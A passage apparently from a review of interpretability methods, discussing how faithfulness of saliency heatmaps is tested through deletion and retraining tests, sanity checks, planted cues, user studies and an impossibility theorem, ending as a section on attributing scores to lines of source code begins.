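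The two measures can favour different masks. The hand-written film-review model described earlier returns 0.9 for "very good", otherwise 0.7 for "nice" and otherwise 0.6 for "good". Take the review that contains both "nice" and "very good":

| Marked words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "very", "good" | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| "good", "nice" | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |

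The first mask contains exactly the words that triggered the rule, but its comprehensiveness is low because "nice" still leads to the same prediction when those words are removed. The second contains the two words with the highest Shapley values. A paper can make either mask look better by reporting only one of the measures.

### Damage or lost evidence

The main objection to all these tests is that a damaged input is out of distribution, so a fall in the score may come from the damage itself. In one example, Kiourti and colleagues added random noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to a picture without removing any part of it, and the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With slightly stronger noise, up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%, although the copies still resembled the original.

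In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in a removal test. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. So the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, and most of the original network's 76-point drop probably came from its unfamiliarity with damaged images.

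This matters more because the damage may lower some methods' curves more than others. Removing scattered dots leaves a very different image from removing one compact region, and one of these images may disrupt the network's prediction more than the other.

### ROAR: retraining on the damaged data

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It computes a heatmap for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour. A new network, starting from random weights, trains on the altered training images and then classifies the altered test images. The more its accuracy falls, the better the heatmap method scores. Because the new network has trained on images altered in this way, their strange appearance should no longer explain the fall.

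They tested 18 variants of heatmap methods with ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on collections of food and bird photographs. They trained five networks on each of 540 modified datasets, some of which kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal. These three methods did no better than an edge filter, which doesn't use the network.

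Hooker and colleagues also tried methods that combine heatmaps from 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps, still did no better than random. Squaring the values before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than random. These two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker ones removed pixels scattered over the image. The researchers could not explain the improvement, and squaring the values of a single heatmap helped only slightly.

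The results give serious reason to doubt the basic gradient methods, but a bad ROAR score doesn't prove that a heatmap is unfaithful. Suppose a dog classifier uses only the face, and its heatmap correctly marks the face. ROAR removes the faces, and the new network learns to recognise dogs by their bodies. Its accuracy hardly falls, so the correct heatmap gets a bad score. A wrong heatmap can also get a good score. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass but its heatmap marks the cow, removing the cows may still lower the new network's accuracy.

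Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the heatmaps, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *GANMEX* (2020) instead treats ROAR as indicating how well a method finds the dataset's key features, since the result comes from a series of new models.

An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues supports the second interpretation, although they use it to defend retraining. Their data has 16 features,

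$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

and the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. All the random quantities come from a standard normal distribution. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so the other 12 features contain no information about the label. The researchers removed those 12 first, as the worst possible ranking would. The accuracy of a linear model fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until the informative features began to disappear. They conclude that the test without retraining rewards a completely wrong ranking.

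The formula suggests instead that the original model does depend on the 12 uninformative features. Every feature contains the shared noise $\eta$, which is much stronger than the signal, and a linear model fitted to all 16 features uses the uninformative ones to subtract this noise. That is why its accuracy falls when they are removed. Retraining hides this dependence because the new model learns to cancel the noise with the other four. In this example, the test without retraining better shows what the original model depends on, while ROAR shows what information is in the data.

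ROAR also seems to favour smooth heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. With integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM did much better than these two, and slightly better than the paper's own method. When the researchers smoothed their method's maps, its result became similar to Grad-CAM's. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so the gain must come from how the test scores smooth maps. One likely reason is that when the removed pixels are scattered, a retrained network can infer their values from neighbouring pixels of almost the same colour.

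*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a later test, ROAD. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, so a good result in either test is weaker evidence for Grad-CAM than it seems.

### Choosing what to put in the gap

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise. The filled region blends into the image, without the sharp outline that a block of constant colour would have. ROAD doesn't retrain the network as ROAR does, so it takes much less compute and tests the original model. But a smooth fill can preserve the rough colours of the removed region, so some of the evidence may remain.

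In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied how much the replacement matters. They applied more than 15 heatmap methods to a ResNet-50 and computed deletion scores on over 2,000 ImageNet images. Across the experiments they used 11 replacements, including black, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed strongly with the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favours a particular method. They found the same instability for a vision transformer.

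A linear model shows why. Take $f = x_1 + 2x_2$ at the input (4, 1), where the output is 6. The gradient is larger for $x_2$, but gradient times input is larger for $x_1$. The table shows the outputs as each feature is replaced in turn.

| Replacement | $x_1$ first | $x_2$ first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6, 2, 0 | 6, 4, 0 | $x_1$ first |
| Noise that lowers each feature by 0.5 on average | 6, 5.5, 4.5 | 6, 5, 4.5 | $x_2$ first |

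In a linear model, replacing a feature with zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE then all give the best possible deletion score. When the replacement is noise, the expected effect depends only on the weight, and they claim that plain gradients are then the best choice. But their proof uses noise between 0 and 1, which raises the output wherever a weight is positive, so the ranking should be the reverse of theirs. Plain gradients are optimal when the noise lowers the features, as in the table. Picard and colleagues' main conclusion still holds, because the best ranking depends on the replacement even for a fully understood linear model.

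Insertion gave more stable rankings on the ResNet-50, but this isn't a good reason to prefer it. Picard and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each damaged image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out of distribution, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to the original. They suggest that insertion mainly measures how quickly a heatmap brings the image back into distribution. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a more stable measure, but the result still depended on the replacement.

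None of the usual replacements for deleted pixels both removed the information and kept the image similar to the network's training images. Those that removed more information made the image less similar. Some were also not neutral, since the network confidently assigned a class to images made up only of the replacement.

Using a generative model to paint in the gap doesn't solve this. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them and a heatmap correctly marks the snow. Given a husky with its background removed, the generative model paints in more snow. The prediction stays the same, so the correct heatmap gets a bad score.

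Picard and colleagues propose tailoring the replacement to each network. They search for an image that brings the activations before the last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the image gives the network almost no evidence for any class. This replacement achieved a better balance between removing information and staying familiar to the network. But they chose those two criteria themselves, and a better balance doesn't establish that the resulting rankings of heatmap methods are correct.

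### A case study with breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* examined the same problem in a medical setting. The researchers trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and compared seven heatmap methods on 116 test scans. They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patches with a fixed value, either extreme black, extreme white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the removed patches from the transformer's attention, so they need no replacement value.

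The table shows deletion scores for some of the methods, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both combine attention weights with gradients.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
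| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The best method beat a random order by only 0.009 with black patches, but by 0.176 with attention masking. The scores with black patches are all close to 1/3, as one would expect if a few patches made the network's output nearly the same for every scan, assuming the test follows each scan's true class. A researcher who used only black patches might conclude that none of the heatmaps were any good.

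The researchers emphasise that the order of the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, depends on what replaces the removed patches. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that black patches hide real differences, because the gaps between the two methods are small and their 95% confidence intervals overlap in every column. Gradient Attention Rollout's slight lead over the first 30% of removals (0.110 against 0.117) is similarly uncertain.

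Grad-CAM's lead over attention rollout came from information about the class. Attention rollout gives one map for all classes, so the researchers also averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes for a fairer comparison. With attention masking, averaging raised Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475, close to random, but raised HiResCAM's only from 0.417 to 0.421. Attention rollout scored 0.413. Someone comparing only the original maps could mistake Grad-CAM's lead for a better way of locating evidence in general.

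The paper mentions two other choices that can affect results but does not test them: the size of the removed pieces, and whether to track the probability of the predicted class or the true class. The choice of class could matter here because the network was only 57% accurate, and the predicted and true classes differ for the other 43% of scans. The study also covers only one network and one task, so its ranking of the methods may not hold for others.

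Attention masking needs no replacement value, and the researchers consider it the most principled of the four options. But a transformer that always had every patch during training may still behave oddly when half of them are missing.

### Training the model on masked inputs

A more direct solution is to train the model on inputs with missing parts from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this a condition of faithfulness. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds language models designed to be interpretable. In their definition, an attribution is faithful with respect to a stated set of interventions, such as masking a token, if it meets two conditions:

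- Agreement: the scores predict how much each intervention changes the output, to within a tolerance $\xi$. If $\Delta$ is the observed change and $\hat\Delta$ the change that the scores imply, then $|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$.
- Validity: the model has trained on inputs altered in this way, or its training explicitly prepared it for them.

ROAR trains a new model on damaged inputs, but a deletion test is valid only if the model being explained was already trained on such inputs. The deletion tests above generally don't meet this condition, because an ordinary classifier has never trained on images with blacked-out regions.

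Their language model, Steerling-8B, meets the validity condition for masked tokens because of how it is trained. For each training text, the procedure picks a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, replaces each token with a special mask token with probability $t$, and trains the model to restore the originals. The model thus learns to treat a mask token as missing information. The score of token $i$ is the drop in the output score when the mask token replaces it, which is occlusion with a replacement that the model was trained on.

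Occlusion has problems even when the masked inputs are familiar to the network. If two tokens can stand in for each other, masking just one doesn't change the output, so both get a score of zero. These scores are correct for masking either token alone, but their sum wrongly implies that masking both would also change nothing. Checking the scores against the effects of masking single tokens is also a weak test, since occlusion computes them from those same effects. A claim of faithfulness in this sense should specify which combinations of tokens it covers.

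The main drawback is having to control the training. Someone explaining an existing model can only fine-tune it on masked inputs, which again produces a different model, as with ROAR. Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees from fine-tuning than from training with masks throughout. Masking also changes the task, because most language models are trained to predict the next token from text without gaps.

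It's less clear how much masking reduces performance. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is the company's own comparison, and it doesn't isolate the effect of masking because it covers the entire design, including a module that represents concepts people can name. The extra 4% of parameters they report belongs to that module.

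### What a good deletion score supports

A deletion score depends on the highlighting method, the model and what replaces the masked input. In the breast scan study, masking patches in Grad-CAM's order lowered the network's confidence much faster than masking them in random order, scoring 0.336 compared with 0.512. This supports the claim that Grad-CAM's maps contain information about which patches this network depends on. The comparison with random order is essential because a random order scored almost as low, 0.355, when the masked patches were replaced with black.

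The score doesn't justify comparing the heatmaps of different models. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) reports more faithful heatmaps for networks trained with contrastive losses, which teach a network to represent images of the same class similarly. The paper recommends such training partly for this reason, but it also cites evidence that these networks are more robust to altered images. Their higher faithfulness scores could therefore partly reflect how they react to damaged images.

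A low deletion score also doesn't prove that the removed pixels were the reason for the prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues write that the aim of deletion is to "fool the classifier as quickly as possible", and a method could do this by finding the pixels whose blackening most disrupts the network's output. Testing several replacements makes this less likely, because pixels that matter only when blackened should lose their advantage under blurring or attention masking. A good insertion score is further evidence that the marked parts can support the prediction, but much of that score may come from images unlike those the network was trained on.

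An average over many images is also weak evidence about any single image. A doctor reading one breast scan needs to know whether the highlighted spot influenced the prediction for that scan. Grad-CAM's average of 0.336 can't show this, but masking the spot in that scan and comparing the result with masking other areas of the same size would provide some direct evidence.

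## Testing highlights against known model behaviour

In a deletion test, it is hard to tell whether the prediction changed because evidence was missing or because the input looked strange. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing highlights on a model whose behaviour they already partly know. The earlier network whose output cannot depend on part of the image is one example. Others are a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and a network trained on data in which only a watermark predicts the label.

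### Random weights and shuffled labels

An edge detector is a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. Its outline of a bird can look like an explanation of the prediction "bird", although the filter involves no neural network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some heatmaps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector. They proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on the network it is supposed to explain.

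The first test replaces the learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and recomputes the heatmap after each step. The second compares heatmaps from a network trained on correct labels with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising its training images, and does no better than guessing on new ones. If a heatmap hardly changes in either test, it can't reflect what the network learned.

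Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test because their maps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. An untrained network can produce much the same detail as a trained one, so the cat's stripes in a Guided Grad-CAM image are poor evidence that the network learned to use stripes.

Adebayo and colleagues report that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed their tests, but the evidence for Grad-CAM is mixed. By the structural similarity index (SSIM), one of several measures they used to compare heatmaps, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 changed about as little as those of Guided Backpropagation.

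For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between maps from before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, because the signs of the scores had changed. When the researchers ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and the outline of the bird was still visible. With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, as gradient times input does. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the product is zero outside the digit, so the digit appears in the map whatever the network has learned.

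Even the plain gradients of an untrained network can trace edges in an image. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a tiny network that slides one 3×3 filter over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering that pixel are active. In an evenly coloured area, all nine are active or all are inactive, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. Near an edge, only some are active, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the heatmap.

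### Why a failed randomisation test can mislead

A heatmap can also stay the same because the trained network and the random one respond to the same object. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A correct heatmap for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may respond to the digit too, so the two heatmaps can look alike even if the method works perfectly.

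Researchers designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape. In their examples, both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the right object for each network. The researchers also joined photographs in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one photograph determined the label. Both methods again highlighted that photograph, while maps from an untrained network covered the whole pair.

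These few chosen pictures refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model, but they don't show that it is reliable for ordinary photographs. If its map of a bird looks the same for a trained and an untrained network, a user can't use that map to find out what the trained network learned.

The choice of similarity measure causes a separate problem. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined SSIM, which compares two maps patch by patch. It is the product of two factors. One compares the average values of the patches, and the other, for patches $a$ and $b$ at the same place, compares their patterns:

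$$\frac{2\,\text{cov}(a, b) + c}{\text{var}(a) + \text{var}(b) + c}.$$

Here cov is the covariance of the two patches, var is the variance within a patch, and $c$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and this factor is close to zero. So a method that ignores the network and draws new random dots every time would get an excellent score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, so they may score well partly because they are noisy rather than because they are sensitive to what the network learned.

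Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the top. In a network $g(\phi(x))$, this makes the upper part $g$ random while the lower part $\phi$ keeps its learned weights. If $\phi$ does not respond to a patch of the image, the whole network does not either, whatever $g$ does, so a faithful heatmap should leave that patch dark before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising a single layer may not change the output much. When Binder and colleagues randomised individual layers of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were still clearly correlated with the old ones.

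This second objection applies only while part of the network keeps its learned weights, so it doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps looked the same after every layer had become random. But both objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. Other tests also produce different rankings. In an occlusion test by Binder and colleagues that replaced patches with a blurred copy, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients.

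Researchers still use the randomisation test, sometimes to draw conclusions it doesn't support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a vision transformer designed to be interpretable. The maps changed a lot when the weights were randomised, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The result does show that the maps depend on the weights, but such maps can still be wrong, as Grad-CAM's highlights on an invisible animal showed.

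### Planted cues in photographs

If a cancer centre adds a timestamp to its X-rays, a network may learn to recognise the timestamp instead of the disease. Developers hope a heatmap would reveal this. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) built datasets in which they knew an accurate network had to use such a cue.

One study took photographs of two easily confused bird species and gave each photograph one of two labels at random, so the species no longer predicted the label. It then altered only the photographs with one label, by adding a watermark, blur or noise, or by changing the brightness or hue. A network can reliably beat chance on new photographs only by detecting the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 reached above 95% accuracy.

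For these networks, almost all of the heatmap's intensity should lie in the region where the alteration could appear. The researchers measured this region in the unaltered photographs too, because a network may predict a label from the watermark's absence. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image. None of the five consistently placed close to 100% of the intensity in the region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% for regions covering 40% of the image, compared with the 40% that a uniformly bright heatmap would have scored.

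The measure is strict, because faint colour spread over a large background adds up. Suppose a watermark covers 5% of an image and its pixels are 20 times as bright in the heatmap as the rest. The watermark would be easy to see, but it would get only $5 \times 20 / (5 \times 20 + 95) = 51\%$ of the intensity. A person may therefore notice a cue even when its percentage is low.

As a network became more accurate during training, it had to rely more on the alteration, but only SHAP's maps for watermarks showed this reliance increasing clearly and consistently. The methods also tended to be better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence. When a prediction was based on a missing watermark, someone looking at the map could easily conclude that the network had used the bird.

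Zhou and colleagues also varied how informative the birds were. They kept each original label with probability $r$ and otherwise flipped it. A perfect network then has an accuracy of 0.5 with neither source of information, 1 with the alteration, and at most $r$ with the bird alone. If the alteration comes first, it adds 0.5. If the bird comes first, the alteration adds at least $1 - r$. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so the alteration should get at least

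$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.5 + 1 - r)}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

of the total gain of 0.5. With $r = 0.8$, for example, this is at least 70%. SHAP followed the expected trend for watermarks but not for the other alterations. This isn't strictly a violation of SHAP's axioms, since the calculation divides up accuracy over many images, whereas SHAP divides up one output. It does show that SHAP's scores can't be read as the importance of a cue for the network's performance.

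### Planted cues in text

In a similar experiment on beer reviews, Zhou and colleagues assigned labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with an attention module reached an accuracy above 97%, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

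This result fits the earlier objection that an LSTM's vector for one word also reflects its neighbours. A noun's vector can carry information about the article beside it, so the network can depend on the article while giving it hardly any attention. For this dataset at least, the experiment shows that attention weights can't be read as attributions.

The difficulty with missing cues also appears inside language models. Xie and Al-Moubayed, who compared attribution scores with interventions on GPT-2 Small, made pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. They either added an opinion clause to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only opinion word, then checked whether the attribution scores identified the internal features whose activation had changed. The AUROC, the probability that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, was 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions,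 where 0.5 is chance. A changed activation doesn't prove that the model used the feature, so this test measures detection of the edit more directly than faithfulness. Still, the pattern matches the watermark results, which came from a different kind of model and different methods.

### Cues that the user does not suspect

When developers already suspect a cue, they can test it without a heatmap by adding it to an image and checking whether the prediction changes. Highlights would be most valuable for finding cues that nobody has thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether highlights can do this, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They trained networks to associate one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network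 as relying on the cue if it predicted that class more than 85% of the time when the cue was added to other images. For comparison, they used networks that did so less than 10% of the time.

The researchers used SSIM to compare heatmaps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table shows the average similarity for networks that rely on the tag and for networks that don't. They did not test Grad-CAM.

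| Method | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: does not | Knees: relies on tag | Knees: does not | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

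If a heatmap showed that the network relied on the tag, the first number in each pair would be much higher than the second. For dogs the two are nearly equal, and with plain gradients the second is higher. So a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. Some of the similarity may come from areas that are dark in both maps, so the numbers don't show how bright the tag looked to a person. No method reliably indicated that the network relied on the blurred background.

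A user who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On such images of hands, the maps from the two kinds of network had SSIM similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't expose an unknown cue. But by their own guide, a score below 0.4 means weak similarity, so for three methods the maps did differ. The better argument for their conclusion is that the user has no clean network for comparison, and an unusual map of an untagged image doesn't show that tags are the problem.

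*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations on this task and claims, more optimistically, that some of them may detect unknown cues. This claim is compatible with the results for tags and stripes if the maps differ measurably between two networks, but a person needs more than that difference to identify the cue in one of them.

### Whether highlights help people predict a model

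Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for deployment, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who were not warned about possible cues, the median for the faulty classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps. For the sound classifier, it was 4 in both cases. The heatmaps raised some doubt about the faulty classifier, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. Among participants who were warned, only those using TCAV, which measures a network's dependence on a concept the user names, clearly rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2.

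Such a rating reflects both how well people understand a model and how cautious they are. A more direct test is to ask them what the model will predict, as Mayne and colleagues did with written explanations. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this test on heatmaps with 1,150 participants. Participants first studied images and the model's predictions for them, either with or without heatmaps. They then predicted the model's output for new images shown without heatmaps. The usefulness score is the accuracy of people who had seen heatmaps divided by that of people who had not, so a score of 1 means that the heatmaps did not help.

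The study used three tasks. In the first, the model relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves. In the second, it classified leaves, which untrained people find difficult. The third used ImageNet photographs and included the model's mistakes. Heatmaps helped on the first two tasks, though some methods helped more than others. None of the methods helped on ImageNet.

A likely reason is that a heatmap shows only location. If it repeatedly highlights snow, a person can learn the rule "snow means wolf" and apply it to new photographs. But when it highlights the animal for both of two similar classes, the person still doesn't know which property of the animal determined the prediction. The maps for shape and colour in TextCAM's cube and ball example were nearly identical for the same reason.

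Colin and colleagues also found that common measures of faithfulness poorly predicted how useful a method was to people. Those measures could still be valid, because a heatmap can be faithful and contain too little information to support a prediction. There may also be simpler ways to help people. According to Adebayo and colleagues, a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues found that heatmaps were no more effective than showing users the most similar training images.

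### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for some common questions, a large family of methods fails in ways that no improvement within the family can fix, though a better formula might remove the failures described so far. The methods in this family are both complete, meaning their scores add up to the change from the baseline, and linear, meaning their scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP are examples.

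The theorem concerns how a model behaves near an input, such as whether slightly increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. It assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to behave in different ways near the input while having suitable values elsewhere. ReLU networks easily meet this condition.

For example, the three single-feature models below all give 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$.

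| Model | Slope at $x = 1$ | Integrated gradients score | Output at $x = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| $2x$ up to $x = 0.75$, then $1.5 - 2(x - 0.75)$ | −2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| $2x$ up to $x = 0.5$, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

Completeness makes the score the same in all three cases, because it depends only on the outputs at the two ends. But a small increase in $x$ raises the first output, lowers the second and leaves the third unchanged, so a user can't tell from the score which of these will happen. Adding features doesn't remove the problem. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, integrated gradients gives each feature the score it would get in a one-feature model.

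Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a limit on any rule that uses the scores to decide between two claims about the model. If the rule accepts a true claim with probability $p$ and rejects a false one with probability $q$, then $p + q$ is at most 1 in the worst case. Random guessing achieves the same total, since accepting any claim with probability $p$, regardless of the scores, means rejecting a false one with probability $1 - p$.

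The theorem shows that these methods can fail completely, but how often their scores mislead in practice is an empirical question. A trained network may behave more regularly than the second function in the table. A user who knows that the model is linear can recover a feature's exact slope by dividing the feature's score by its distance from the baseline. The scores also remain a correct division of the change from the baseline, which is what they were designed to be. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or Grad-CAM, which are not complete in general, but that doesn't show that they are reliable.

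Direct queries are not affected either. Running the three models at $x = 0.9$ distinguishes them, as the last column shows. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know about a model, then testing that by evaluating the model repeatedly. For a suspected watermark, this means comparing predictions with and without it. But this approach requires a specific question, and people often turn to heatmaps because they don't have one.

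### Networks that predict from their own explanation

Another response to these failures is to build the explanation into the network, so that no separate method can get it wrong. Rationale models do this for text. One part of the model selects some words and a second part predicts from those words alone, so the selection is a mask that the prediction provably depends on.

The mask can still contain words that the second part ignores. Zhou and colleagues tested two rationale models on the beer reviews. When every article was informative, both models selected almost exactly the articles, except one model at its lowest selection rate. When only the articles in one half of each review were informative, the models also selected articles from the other half and missed some informative ones, especially the model trained by reinforcement learning. A reader would wrongly conclude that all the selected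 articles had influenced the prediction.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, propose a similar idea for images. Their Pointwise-interpretable Networks, or PiNets, compute a coefficient for every pixel and obtain the class score from

$$y = a + \sum_d \pi_d(x)\, z_d,$$

where $z_d$ is the value of pixel $d$, $\pi_d(x)$ its coefficient and $a$ a constant. An encoder network reads the image, and a decoder network turns the result into the coefficients. For any one image, the prediction is a weighted sum like that of a linear model, but the weights change from image to image. The relation between heatmap and score is the same as in CAM, except that the terms belong to pixels rather than to positions in a late feature map.

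Lobet and Chiaromonte compared PiNets with Grad-CAM on artificial images that contained squares, circles and triangles in different shades of grey. The networks had to detect whether an image contained a triangle. They trained 30 networks of each kind and measured how well the highlights matched the pixels of the triangles. Without a threshold, PiNets did better than Grad-CAM. When they used the true triangle pixels to choose the best threshold for each method, a basic PiNet did worse than Grad-CAM. It caught up if they averaged ten networks or added a training penalty for heatmaps that changed when the network saw only the highlighted pixels. Giving the network the correct pixels for 25 training images made its masks nearly perfect, but then the training also taught it what a plausible explanation looks like.

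With an unsuitable decoder, PiNets still classified the images accurately and the formula still held exactly, but the heatmaps looked random. The encoder can detect whether there is a triangle, and the decoder can then pass on the answer by raising coefficients anywhere in the image, since only their weighted sum matters. The heatmap then correctly describes the last step of the calculation but doesn't show how the network detected the triangle. An explanation is therefore not always informative just because the prediction is calculated from it, and a PiNet's decoder has to be designed to prevent such shortcuts.

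More detailed training targets may help. In a second experiment, Lobet and Chiaromonte trained a PiNet on satellite images to predict only how many pixels were flooded, not which ones. Its heatmaps had an intersection over union of 0.256 with the hand-drawn flood areas, compared with 0.332 for a network with the same encoder and decoder trained with a label for every pixel. This is a good result for such limited information, but the score measures agreement with human annotations, so it supports plausibility more than faithfulness.

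Each coefficient can also depend on the entire image. In an example from Lobet and Chiaromonte, a photograph shows a cat beside a litter box. The heatmap may lie on the cat and add up exactly to the score, even though the network gave those pixels high coefficients because it recognised the litter box. To check this, one can multiply the image by its heatmap, which removes the box if the heatmap left it dark, and run the network on the result. In this test on the artificial shapes, the accuracy of most kinds of PiNet fell by widely varying amounts. The averaged networks had the smallest and most consistent drops. The test again gives the network an altered image, so part of the drop may come from the image's unfamiliar appearance, except perhaps in the version whose training included such images.

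## Highlighting tokens and lines of source code

Heatmap methods rely on making small changes to an input or removing parts of it, and both are harder with code. A pixel can be made slightly darker, but no token lies halfway between `<` and `<=`. The gradient for a token's embedding therefore describes changes that no edit to the program could produce. Deleting a bracket can leave code that doesn't parse, and deleting a variable's declaration leaves the variable undefined where later lines use it. A network still returns an output for such code, though its training data may have contained few broken programs.

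Names cause a different difficulty. Renaming a variable consistently doesn't change what a program does, but a network may well depend on the name. The parts that matter may also lie far apart, as they could in a longer version of this C function:

```c
1  void greet(char *name) {
2      char buf[16];
3      log_event(LOG_INFO, "greeting", name, strlen(name), time(NULL));
4      strcpy(buf, name);
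5  }
```

Line 4 copies a name of any length into a buffer of 16 bytes, so a long name overwrites neighbouring memory. Neither line 2 nor line 4 is a fault by itself. If hundreds of lines separated them, the kind of smooth highlight that works on photographs would either miss one of them or cover everything in between.

### From token scores to lines

Single tokens are too small a unit for most readers, partly because tokenizers split names such as `readFile` into pieces, so researchers combine token scores into scores for lines, statements or nodes of the syntax tree. The scores in the table are invented for the function above, and each name, keyword, number, string or symbol is one token.

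| Line | Tokens | Sum | Mean | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
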